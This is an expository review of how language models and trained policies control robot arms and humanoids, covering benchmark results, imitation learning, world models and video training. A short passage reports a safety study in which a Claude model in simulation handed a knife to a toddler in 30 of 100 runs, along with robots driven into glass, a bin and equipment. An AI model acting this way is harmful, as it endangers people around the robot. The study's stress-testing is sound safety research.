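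The results were different on three new tasks, which used scenes from the benchmark but had different goals. MolmoAct completed none of them. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had accepted most of its proposals on the familiar tasks, now accepted far fewer, so they had some ability to recognise a movement that wouldn't work, but they seldom managed to correct it. Only Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the new tasks. Older Claude models accepted proposals about as often as before, even though MolmoAct was now failing.

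These trials suggest that what language models know can help a robot policy in situations its recorded experience doesn't cover. The evidence is thin, since each model made only 36 attempts at the new tasks, but it fits the earlier finding that text contains a good deal of information about the purpose of an action and very little about the movement.

Many of the models' failures with the arm came from not knowing where objects were. The researchers gave the models a cursor, a small red cross that they could move over the picture from the gripper's camera to get the name and distance of the object under it. On a set of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%, or from 3 to 16 attempts out of 50. The model and the commands available to the arm were unchanged, so about a quarter of the attempts had failed because the model lacked this information. Coloured depth maps and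 labelled outlines of objects contain similar information but made little difference, so the models were evidently better at using a number they were given than at reading one off a picture.

The models showed the same weakness in navigation. A trained walking policy moved the Go2's legs, and the model chose only how fast the robot moved forwards, moved sideways or turned. On eleven tasks, such as finding a marked table or getting through a maze, the best average score was 54 out of 100. Telling the model the robot's heading in degrees helped in every configuration tested. The models could also learn a short route from a map after a few practice runs. But neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 finished a longer course even once after twenty practice runs, so they had probably learned one sequence of commands rather than how to plan a route.

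In the real office, no model completed a loop of the corridors. Some treated a turn into a corridor as complete when it was not, and turned again. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot towards the glass until someone stopped it. Opus 4.6 detected a small bin, inferred that it was out of the way because it was left of centre in the picture, and walked the robot into the bin.

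All of the balancing results also overstate the models' ability, because the simulator paused while each model chose its next command. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers didn't pause the arm tests, because an arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while it waits.

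### Arms under direct control after July

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, soon surpassed the 5.5%. Within weeks of its release, several groups had connected it to robot arms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra chose every hand position, and inverse kinematics and path-planning software carried out the movements, with no trained policy in between. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, ahead of all 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which averaged 19.3%.

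GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% of attempts through the same interface, so the software around the model cannot explain Astra's success. The comparison with the robot policies is less even, because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it, which the published policies did not have.

The averages also hide two very different sets of abilities.

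| Task | Astra (%) | Best robot policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60.0 | 4.7 |
| Stack blocks as a sentence describes | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Sort objects as a sentence describes | 30.0 | 0.7 |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| Build a tower | 2.0 | 78.7 |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0.0 | 59.3 |

Astra did better than the robot policies when the hard part of a task was working out what to do, but worse when the hard part was physically doing it. In one mahjong task, the researchers saw Astra choose the correct tile, but it completed none of its 50 attempts, while the best robot policy completed 90%.

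Astra did worse when it was given a recorded example of the task. Zhang and colleagues repeated 340 attempts after showing it a successful run from a different layout. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when the example described the movement in words. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were right only in the example's layout. At least in this form, demonstrations in a prompt are a poor substitute for training on them.

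Feedback from its own movements may have been more useful to Astra. Another test reversed the robot's coordinates without explanation, so that a command to go forwards moved the hand back. Astra still picked up the object in four of eight layouts that it had solved under normal conditions. In one of them, it wrote that it had forward and back the wrong way round. Sutton complained that models that learn by imitation cannot check themselves while in use. Astra seems to have compared what it expected with what it saw, although what it learned did not carry over to the next attempt.

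Whether a trained policy still helps such a model depends on how well that policy suits the task. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tests Astra both alone and as the supervisor of π0.5, a widely used VLA.

| Tasks | π0.5 alone (%) | Astra alone (%) | Astra supervising π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from RoboDojo | 16 | 26 | 48 |
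| Ten from RoboLab | 36 | 98 | 92 |

On the RoboDojo tasks, which π0.5 had trained on, Astra did almost twice as well with π0.5's suggestions as without them. These tasks need two arms and careful contact, as in folding clothes. Astra left about 86% of the movement to π0.5 and changed the rest. On the RoboLab tasks, which π0.5 had not trained on, Astra did slightly better without the suggestions. These tasks mostly involve picking things up with one arm and putting them somewhere. The figure for π0.5 alone on RoboDojo comes from published results that the Galbot Team adjusted to match its choice of tasks, so comparisons with it are approximate.

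These supervisors did better than the policy alone, whereas the July supervisors made performance worse. This must be partly because Astra is a better model. MolmoAct also generally did well on the July tasks, so a supervisor could improve little by intervening, while π0.5 made many mistakes that a supervisor could correct.

Training on movement mattered more for robot hands with fingers. On another of the team's simulated benchmarks, Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100, π0.5 alone scored 44.2 and the two together scored 61.6. Astra sometimes closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away.

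Trials on real robot arms show a similar split between easy and precise movements. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Zhang and colleagues stopped their trials on real robots after Astra's commands damaged equipment.

Progress has been quick, however. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, attempt sixteen tasks thirty times each on real two-armed robots. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from another Chinese site, 量子位, reports that the model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from GPT-6 Astra's 19.6% two months earlier. It also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done in this test before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 attempts.

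### Humanoids at work

In July, no model could lift a Unitree G1 humanoid off the floor, but in November a G1 was playing a toy piano. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave language models control of a simulated G1 in a benchmark called AA-Robotics-Sim. Its ten tasks include making a chess move, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, watering plants and loading a dishwasher.

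Each model first practises a task once in each of five scenes, and may write notes and programs while it does so. The testers then erase everything except those files and restart the model in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details such as the melody. The score therefore partly reflects what the model learned from practice.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra was perfect on the piano, the abacus and the conveyor task with the cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Part of the explanation may be that piano keys and abacus beads stay attached to something while the robot works on them, whereas a plate can slip out of the robot's hand and a shirt changes shape as soon as the robot touches it.

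Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. A ready-made walking controller would explain these perfect scores. If the models had been coordinating the robot's 29 joints themselves, the weaker ones would likely have fallen over, since they did much worse than Astra at other tasks. Artificial Analysis describes the models as controlling the humanoid directly, but this probably means that they told it where to go and other software moved its legs.

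Work by the Galbot Team supports this reading. On HumanoidBench, a set of 30 simulated tasks, Astra gave instructions to trained controllers that moved the whole body, and it beat the published results of conventional learning methods on 13 tasks. In a separate test on an obstacle course, a trained controller again produced the joint movements, but Astra had to specify the body's motion moment by moment, and it failed all five attempts. Astra still could not manage balance and gait in September, and it seems unlikely that every model in AA-Robotics-Sim had learned to do so within two months.

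The July and November figures are therefore compatible. In July, Berman and colleagues tested whether a model could make a humanoid stand, while the November walking task probably tested whether a model could find its way. The models themselves have clearly improved at using the arms, however. Astra scored 98% on the RoboLab tasks using hand commands much like those that produced 5.5% in July, without help from a trained policy. The RoboLab tasks may have been easier, but GPT-5.5's result on RoboDojo shows that models can differ greatly on the same tasks.

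*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) makes the division of labour explicit on a real G1 robot by giving Astra a library of skills for walking to a place, picking up, putting down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, with Astra choosing where to look, and Astra used the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room. A person then said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it. The medicine was out of sight in a drawer, which the system found from stored pictures.

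To open the drawer, the robot lined its hand up with the handle, hooked it and walked backwards. Few manuals would describe opening a drawer that way, but the method suits a humanoid whose legs are stronger than its fingers. The skill already contained this method, so Astra did not have to invent it. The language model decided that this drawer needed to be opened at that point. Huh and colleagues demonstrate two jobs in one kitchen, which shows that the arrangement can succeed but not how often it would.

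Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November 2026, tests whole jobs, such as making milk tea or scanning goods at a till. The same models attempted the same sixteen simulated jobs in two forms. In one form, the model moved two free-floating grippers. In the other, it controlled a mobile robot with two arms and the usual joint limits. The Chinese news site 新浪科技, in *具身操控双双封0！* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the jobs with the floating grippers, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. None of the nine models completed any of the jobs with the robot's body.

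The jobs were the same, so the fall from five to zero shows how much harder they are when the model has to control a body. It has to decide what the hands should do and also find a way of standing and reaching that the arms allow. However, each model tried each job only once in each form, and a score of zero doesn't indicate how close any of them came.

The length of the jobs was a difficulty too. With the floating grippers, Opus 5.5 completed nearly half of the separate steps when each began from a correctly prepared scene, but only two whole jobs. If a job had five steps and the model had a 49% chance at each, it would finish

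0.49⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3% of such jobs. In practice the steps also affect one another, since coffee that the robot has pressed too loosely will spoil the next stage. Fable 5.2 did best partly by writing code to examine its pictures and keep track of the work, but it took about five hours over each job.

### Knowledge, perception, speed and skill

These models rarely fail because they misunderstand the instruction. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), Astra always identified the right objects and what each was for, even on a robot it had never controlled, but policies trained for the robot were still better at carrying out the movement. Zhang and colleagues describe similar failures, in which a hand lifted too low, approached at the wrong angle, or knocked over a tower on the way to the next block. They say the models lack physical common sense, but note that their tests can't distinguish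 this from poor vision or an awkward interface. The cursor experiment in July suggests that poor vision causes at least some of the apparent clumsiness.

A model that knows the right thing to do may still not recognise the situation that calls for it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, both as written descriptions and in a simulator where the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always acted well in the written versions. In the simulator, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so this rate doesn't measure how often models would fail in ordinary use. It does show that a written test can miss most of the problem, because the description tells the model that a toddler is present, which it would otherwise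 have to notice for itself.

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, found that limiting the model to high-level choices did not avoid these difficulties on a real robot with two arms. When Astra watched through the cameras and chose the movements, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. When Astra picked from a list of ready-made motions with written descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier test. A description such as "reach forward and grasp" doesn't specify whether the motion will reach a particular object where it lies. HomeBody's skills avoid this problem by taking a target in the camera image and adjusting the motion as they go.

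Slowness limits all the direct methods. In the Galbot Team's obstacle-course trials, thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra at an average of 40 seconds each, or more than two and three-quarter hours of waiting. Robot arms tolerate delay better, but they are slow too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the leading language model finishes one attempt in ten. Each finished task takes about half an hour and costs $115. A faster model would remove the wait even if it understood actions no better, so slowness is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand an action.

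### How much of this comes from text

None of these successes can be credited to text alone. The models had also learned from images and by reinforcement learning, as the leading ones now do, and during the trials they kept learning from camera images and the results of their own movements. The testers also supplied text of their own. For example, Zhang and colleagues told Astra the height of the table, the reach of the arms and the directions of the axes.

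The developers may also have trained the newest models on robot control. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those that write better code usually control robots better too. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points above that trend. On Playground's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of beating a rival, so Astra's odds are about nine times what its coding ability would predict. Playground believes that companies have begun to tune their models for robots, but it has no direct evidence, and other kinds of training could have had the same effect. Williams connects the first Astra's ability to its skill at building three-dimensional models on a computer, which is also a kind of practice in acting, though without a body.

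Berman and colleagues came closest to comparing words with pictures when they replaced the camera images with descriptions of the scene written by another model, Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions because they had been getting less information from the images than from text about them. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse because they could get more from the images than the descriptions included. But the experiment changed only what the models received during the trial, and all of them had already learned from images. To measure what text contributes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without images and records of action, then connect them to the same robot arm through the same interface.

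## Robot models trained on demonstrations and video

The policies that beat Astra at building towers and inserting tubes learned their movements from recordings. But most of them build on a model that already handles images and text, so they show what recorded behaviour adds to knowledge that came partly from text.

### Turning a vision-language model into a policy

A vision-language model cuts an image into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. It combines these lists with those for the words of a question, then predicts an answer token by token. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2023, treated robot commands as another kind of answer. The method has four steps:

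1. People steer a robot while a computer stores each camera image with the instruction and the command that followed.
2. Engineers use binning with 256 slots and assign every slot to a token already in the model's vocabulary.
3. They train the model to answer "What should the robot do to open the drawer?" with the tokens of the demonstrator's command. They mix in ordinary questions about pictures so that the model doesn't forget what it knew.
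4. On the robot, the model may output only tokens that stand for slots. Software converts them into numbers, the arm moves, and the cycle repeats with a new image.

Training a model to control a robot doesn't require changing the network's design or its loss. In Google's tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT-1, which lacked RT-2's training on web images and text. When told to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur. But its developers reported that the web data had given the robot no new movements. It could apply a grasp learned from the demonstrations to an unfamiliar object.

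Tokens can lose information about the verb, as the tokenizer experiments showed. Generating them is also slow, because the model has to produce them one after another. The largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three commands a second.

The company Physical Intelligence took another approach with π0 in October 2024. It attached a smaller network to a vision-language model, and this network outputs fifty commands at once as ordinary numbers. It learns by a method called flow matching, which Lin, Arora and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, also use. If A is a demonstrator's stretch of commands and N is random noise of the same size, training mixes the two:

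A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)N

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network receives the mixture, the images, the instruction and τ, and is trained to predict A − N, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

Suppose the demonstrator moved the hand 12 millimetres and the noise is −4. The mixture halfway between them is 4, and the right direction is 12 − (−4) = 16. Adding half of 16 to 4 gives the demonstrated 12. When the policy runs on a robot, it has no demonstration to aim at, so it starts from noise and follows its own predicted directions in a few small steps.

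Starting from noise helps a policy avoid averaging different demonstrations. If a cup stands in front of the drawer, some demonstrators will reach round its left side and others round its right. A policy that outputs the single movement with the smallest squared error will tend to reach down the middle and knock the cup over. With flow matching, the policy reaches left or right depending on the starting noise. A model that outputs actions as tokens can also handle this case, because it can give each route its own probability.

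### How copied behaviour drifts

Both designs learn by behavioural cloning, and their training covers only the situations that demonstrators reached. If every demonstrator brought the hand to the middle of the drawer's handle, but the policy moves it five millimetres to the left of that point, the camera image will differ slightly from any in the recordings. The next command is then less reliable and may move the hand further away. These errors can build up until the fingers close beside the handle, and the data contains no examples of how to recover from that position.

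Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the policy makes an error at any one step while it is still in a situation the demonstrators visited, and let the task last T steps. The chance that it has made an error by step t is at most tε. In the worst case, a single error spoils every step from then on, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

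ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

With an error rate of one in 10,000 steps, the expected number of bad steps is at most about 0.5 in a 100-step task and 2 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the worst case. If the policy always recovered immediately, the expected number would be the error rate times the number of steps (εT), and doubling the length would only double it.

An error rate of 1% sounds low, but if errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is

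0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. At the thirty commands a second that CALVIN's robot receives, 100 steps last little more than three seconds.

Real robots do better than this because many errors are harmless. A drawer usually opens even if the hand is two millimetres off centre. The quadratic growth isn't inevitable in theory either. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proved that, under certain conditions, cloning needs no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one. The conditions include that the total reward doesn't grow with the task's length (for example, the robot earns one point for finishing) and that the policy is no harder to learn for long tasks.

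Engineers reduce drift partly by making the policy decide less often. A policy that outputs 32 commands and carries out 24 of them before it takes a new observation makes five decisions in 100 steps. But it can't react to a slipping handle until it finishes those 24 commands.

Another remedy is to collect data in the situations that the policy's own actions lead to. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the policy act while an expert gives the right action at each step. Training the policy on the expert's answers can make errors grow roughly in proportion to T again, provided the expert can recover from a mistake. Physical Intelligence did something similar with π*0.6 in November 2025. People took over when the robot went wrong, and the policy also learned from its own successes and failures. The company reported that this more than doubled the number of jobs finished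 per hour on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso. This training goes beyond imitation by supplying some of the feedback from consequences that Sutton says imitation lacks.

### Many tasks in one policy

A robot policy that has learned to open cupboards and lift pans may need fewer demonstrations to learn to open drawers. Researchers test this idea with large behaviour models, each a single policy trained on hundreds of tasks. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute compared such models with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The large models' 1,700 hours of training data included more than 500 of the institute's own tasks.

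The trials were unusually careful for robotics. The team ran 1,800 on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The real-robot trials compared policies blind, in random order and from controlled starting positions. After some further training on a new task, a large behaviour model matched the single-task policies with a fifth to a third of the data for that task.

The advantage was clearest when conditions changed. The team tested sixteen simulated tasks that had been in the training data. Under normal conditions, the large model, after further training on each task, reliably beat the single-task policy on three of them. When the researchers altered the test conditions, it was better on ten. It was reliably worse on one task in each case. One of these was turning a cup upside down, where the robot stayed in its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

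Without the further training, the large model did about as well as the single-task policies in simulation but worse on real robots under normal conditions. Its worse results on real robots may be partly due to a data-processing error that the team discovered only after the trials. Training on many tasks therefore seems most useful as preparation for learning a particular one.

### Which added data helps

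In 2026, Lin and colleagues, most of them at the same institute, tested the effect of adding other kinds of data to the training. Their policies started from PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model from Google, and learned from 523 hours of the institute's demonstrations. The researchers added the other data one kind at a time and compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones.

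| Added data | Effect on changed scenes, new tasks and instructions |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers about images | Large improvement |
| Written descriptions of the robot's own recordings | Improvement |
| Written descriptions of videos of people | Improvement |
| Demonstrations from other robots | Improvement |
| The robot's movements as tokens | No reliable gain |
| Movement codes inferred from video | Gain only when robot data is scarce |

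None of these additions reliably changed how often the robot succeeded at familiar tasks under familiar conditions.

The written descriptions covered recordings that the policy was already learning to copy, so they added words but no new movements. A simple program wrote some of them by turning changes in the hand's position into stock phrases. GPT-5 wrote others from frames of the recordings, and these helped more with new tasks and instructions than the program's did. Lin and colleagues think the descriptions help the model connect language with movement early in training, since using them again in a later phase didn't help further.

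Training on questions about images helped in both phases, especially with instructions that named objects the robot had never handled. Training on robot data alone made the vision-language model lose knowledge about pictures and words that a policy evidently needs to follow instructions. The extra questions helped preserve that knowledge.

The policy trained on all the useful kinds of data combined succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at new simulated tasks. It completed an average of 69.4% of the work in real-world tests of following instructions. Lin and colleagues report improvements of 36.4% and 45.3%, respectively, over training on robot data alone.

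These results don't isolate the contribution of text, because nearly all the added language came with pictures and the comparison policy also started from a model trained on both. They suggest that language mostly helps a robot choose the right object and the right skill. Another test raises the possibility that it also helps with precision. Given 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, one of which included capping a bottle, the combined policy completed 90.2% of the work on average. Policies trained only on robot data often failed for lack of precision, for example by misaligning the cap. But the combined policy had also learned from 1,150 hours of demonstrations on other robots, which may explain its greater precision.

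### Scaling claims and current systems

Some companies expect that more demonstrations will be enough. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI said that it had trained its model GEN-0 on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It claimed a scaling law of the form

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of training data, L is the error on later tasks, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. It also said that its smaller models stopped absorbing new data while those with about seven billion parameters or more kept improving.

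The company reported these findings from its own data, and L measures how well the model predicts the next recorded action. The findings are useful evidence that the model learns from the extra hours, but we can't tell from a lower error how many more drawers the robot would open. Results on shared benchmarks are more modest. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a policy trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded trajectories. The policy averages 14.4% on RoboDojo, compared with Astra's 22.5%, although the two averages weight the tasks differently.

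The π models do better on some of these tests than on others. π0.5, from April 2025, averages 7.1% on RoboDojo. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of fifty tasks for a two-armed robot, it succeeds in 70.7% of attempts when the scene looks like the demonstrations and in 46.0% when the background, lighting, clutter and table height vary.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA, on 10 November 2026. According to the company's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the model can control robots ranging from a tabletop arm to a whole humanoid, including hands with 22 separately controlled movements. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks and reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's, depending on the type of task. The Chinese technology site 智东西 gives some individual results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox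 lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

The model also worked in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96% success rate. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company didn't disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial. It's also unclear what counted as one success. If the figure is for single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would fill a twenty-bracket container without a mistake only 44% of the time.

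Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked progress on the task. Even a vision-language-action model (VLA) with its own knowledge of language was therefore only one of the system's two parts. Similarly, Astra performed best on RoboDojo when paired with a lower-level trained policy.

### Learning actions from video that doesn't record them

Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, whereas a huge number of videos already show people doing everyday tasks such as opening drawers. But the videos don't include robot commands, so a policy can't learn from them by cloning, which trains it to match recorded commands.

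One solution is to infer a substitute, called a latent action. An inverse model I receives two frames a short time apart and compresses the change between them into a short code z. A forward model F receives only the first frame and z, and has to reconstruct the second:

z = I(oₜ, oₜ₊ₖ)

ôₜ₊ₖ = F(oₜ, z)

Training reduces the difference between the real later frame and the reconstruction ô. Because the code z is too short to hold the whole picture, it has to record what changed, which in a kitchen video is often the movement of a hand. A policy can then learn to predict z from the first frame and an instruction. The policy then learns to convert these codes into commands from a smaller set of robot demonstrations.

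However, the code records whatever makes the next frame easier to reconstruct. If the person filming turns their head, z may encode the turn and not the drawer. This may partly explain the weak results that Lin and colleagues found. Latent actions from 2,271 hours of human video, together with the robot recordings, helped policies that had few robot demonstrations, but the benefit faded as demonstrations were added. Adding a phase of latent-action training before training on all their robot data gave no gain over the robot data alone. Written descriptions of the same human videos did help.

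Another way to use video is to train a world model, which first learns how scenes change and later learns how a robot's actions change them. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, trained on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of each clip hidden. It predicted a summary of the hidden parts, made by a copy of its own encoder, rather than the missing pixels, so it could ignore details such as the grain of a wooden drawer.

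Meta then trained an additional network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID. Given the encoded image and a possible movement, this network predicts the encoding of the next image. To carry out a task, the robot receives a photograph of the goal and searches for the movements a₁ to a_H that minimise

‖P(E(o), a₁, …, a_H) − E(o_goal)‖

where E is the encoder, P is the predictor, o is the current image, and the bars measure the distance between the predicted encoding and the goal's. The robot carries out the first movement, looks again and repeats the search.

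The training used no instructions, rewards or demonstrations of the test tasks, and none of the data came from the laboratories where the robots were tested. The robots picked up objects and put them elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan, and longer tasks needed photographs of intermediate steps to guide the search. This is the clearest case of a robot getting much of its physical knowledge from video without starting from a language model, but the system is still far from being able to follow a verbal instruction to tidy a kitchen.

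### Predicting the scene and the movement together

World-action models (WAMs) combine a world model with a policy. They start from models that predict video, while vision-language-action models (VLAs) start from vision-language models (*HuGe*, 2026). WAMs are appealing partly because the first stage of training can work without action data. *Long-WAM* (2026), for example, first trains on roughly 10,000 hours of clips by video prediction alone, so its sources don't have to describe movement in the same coordinates or come from robots with the same joints.

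The most detailed test so far is *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). The team assembled 50,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. They built their model by adding a network for actions to Wan2.2, an openly available video generator.

The researchers' video comes with estimates of how the hands moved, unlike the video used for latent actions. They reduced each hand to a position, an orientation and a number between 0 and 1 for the distance between the thumb and index finger, which represents how far a gripper is open. Two hands need sixteen numbers at each moment. Because the datasets measured hands in different ways, the researchers converted all the measurements to the camera's point of view and aligned the wrist axes. In a test with 1,000 hours of video, this conversion alone raised success in fully randomised scenes from 18.0% to 26.4%.

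After learning from people, the model trained on fifty robot demonstrations of each RoboTwin task, all recorded in plain, tidy scenes. The team then tested it in scenes with new backgrounds, and in scenes where the clutter, lighting and table height also varied.

| Hours of human video | New backgrounds (%) | Everything varied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 49.1 | 21.5 |
| 5,000 | 62.4 | 32.2 |
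| 50,000 | 73.2 | 42.9 |

In scenes like those in the demonstrations, the robot succeeded 87% to 89% of the time, regardless of how much human video the model was trained on. Fifty demonstrations of each task were evidently enough to teach the movements in those scenes. The human video helped the robot apply the movements when the scene looked different.

With new backgrounds, the first 100 hours brought an improvement of about 20 points, and the next 49,900 brought 24. Ma and colleagues describe the trend with a straight line:

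success = a + b log₁₀(hours)

On such a line, each gain of the same size requires ten times as much video as the last. Training on the larger collections also used more computation, because the model processed more examples at each step, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

Variety matters as well as quantity. One comparison used two series of collections matched for length. The smaller collections had few tasks and scenes in one series and many in the other. Performance improved more steeply in the series where variety grew along with the hours. Both series ended with the same 5,000-hour collection, so the steeper improvement means that the less varied collections started from a lower level. A model therefore learns more from 100 hours recorded in many kitchens and workshops than from 100 hours recorded in a few.

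The gains carried over to real robots in a small trial of four tasks. In one task, putting things away in a drawer, the robot trained without human video succeeded in six of ten attempts under familiar conditions and in none of ten after the researchers changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both. When trained with human video, it succeeded in nine of ten attempts under familiar conditions and seven of ten after the changes. Across all four tasks, training with human video raised the number of successes under the changed conditions from one in 40 attempts to 27.

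### Does watching teach without the hand movements?

Ma and colleagues also tested what human video contributes without the hand movements in their data. They took 1,000 hours of the video and switched off the part of the loss that concerns actions. The resulting policy succeeded in 70.4% of attempts in familiar scenes, about the same as the 69.5% for a policy trained without human video. With new backgrounds, its success rate was about 13%, and longer training didn't help. A version that also learned hand movements for half of the footage reached 40.4% and was still improving.

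This is strong evidence that training on recorded movement adds something that training on video doesn't, at least in this design. The version tested chose its actions from the current image and never used its own predictions of the future, so it may have had little chance to benefit from learning to predict video.

Other versions did use those predictions. They first generated a short video of what should happen next, then worked out which movements would bring it about. To open a drawer, for example, a model would generate video of the drawer sliding out, then find commands to match. In one experiment, the same trained model succeeded in 73.4% of attempts in familiar scenes when it acted on the current image alone and in 82.0% when it generated the video first. Predicting an effect can therefore help a policy choose an action, as Sutton's argument suggests.

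*OpenWAM* (Yu, 2026) found a setting where video alone was enough to teach a robot new tasks. The system had two parts, a video predictor and an inverse model that infers which command leads from one image to the next. When Yu trained the video predictor on four new LIBERO tasks and left the inverse model unchanged, the robot succeeded in 84.0% of attempts.

That result depended on the data used to train the inverse model. A similar model trained only on demonstrations reached 21.5%. The successful version was also trained on counterfactual data, which shows what happens after commands that a demonstrator wouldn't have given. Demonstrations of good behaviour contain little of this information, which a robot needs when its hand ends up somewhere unexpected. Video can show a robot what a task should look like, but the robot must already have learned what its commands do.

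Human video can also be as useful for training as recordings of robots. Ma and colleagues pretrained models on one or the other, then gave them the same final training. Models pretrained on 1,000 hours of people working did better in all three kinds of scene than those pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot demonstrations. With only 100 hours of each, the robot recordings worked slightly better in unfamiliar scenes. Most of the recorded robots were of different makes from the one tested, so both kinds of data came mainly from bodies unlike the test robot's. Human hands differ more from a gripper than another robot's hands do, but people work in many more places.

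Combining robot and human data gave the best results. The team's second model, HumanWAM-Goal, learned from 14,600 hours of robot data and received an image of the desired result with each task. Adding 45,900 hours of human data raised its average success from 20.0% to 30.5% on 20 real tasks that were not in its training data.

WAMs don't clearly surpass VLAs. They hold most of the top places on RoboTwin, but a VLA called DM0.5 has the best average in the team's comparison on RoboDojo, at 18.0%. The model trained only on human video before its robot demonstrations averages 14.2% on RoboDojo. It succeeds in 33.0% of attempts at long tasks and 20.5% at precise ones, but only 1.5% at tasks with open-ended instructions that its robot training had left out. Ma and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to a design that has nothing specifically for memory or reasoning.

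### Is text too thin a source?

Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years and later founded a company to build world models, argues that language carries too little information about the physical world. His best-known argument is a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and some two million nerve fibres connect the eyes to the brain. If each carries one byte a second, the child has received

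16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is roughly as much as the text that trains the largest language models. No one could read that much text in a thousand lifetimes. An earlier version of the calculation assumed ten bytes per fibre and less text, and put the child fifty times ahead.

The exact ratio matters little, because bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner can find out. A minute of looking at a closed drawer produces many bytes but almost no new information, while the sentence "the drawer sticks in wet weather" sums up months of observation in a few dozen bytes. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a learner discovers how things behave by predicting one part of what it sees from another. His stronger point is that much of what a child learns by watching and handling things, such as how far a drawer slides before it tips, is seldom written down.

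LeCun thinks predicting every pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could foresee, so instead of models that generate video, he favours models like V-JEPA 2, which predict a summary. He also claims that a system that plans with such a model would be easier to control. The success of WAMs built on video generators is some evidence against his view of pixel prediction, but it supports his view that prediction helps a robot act.

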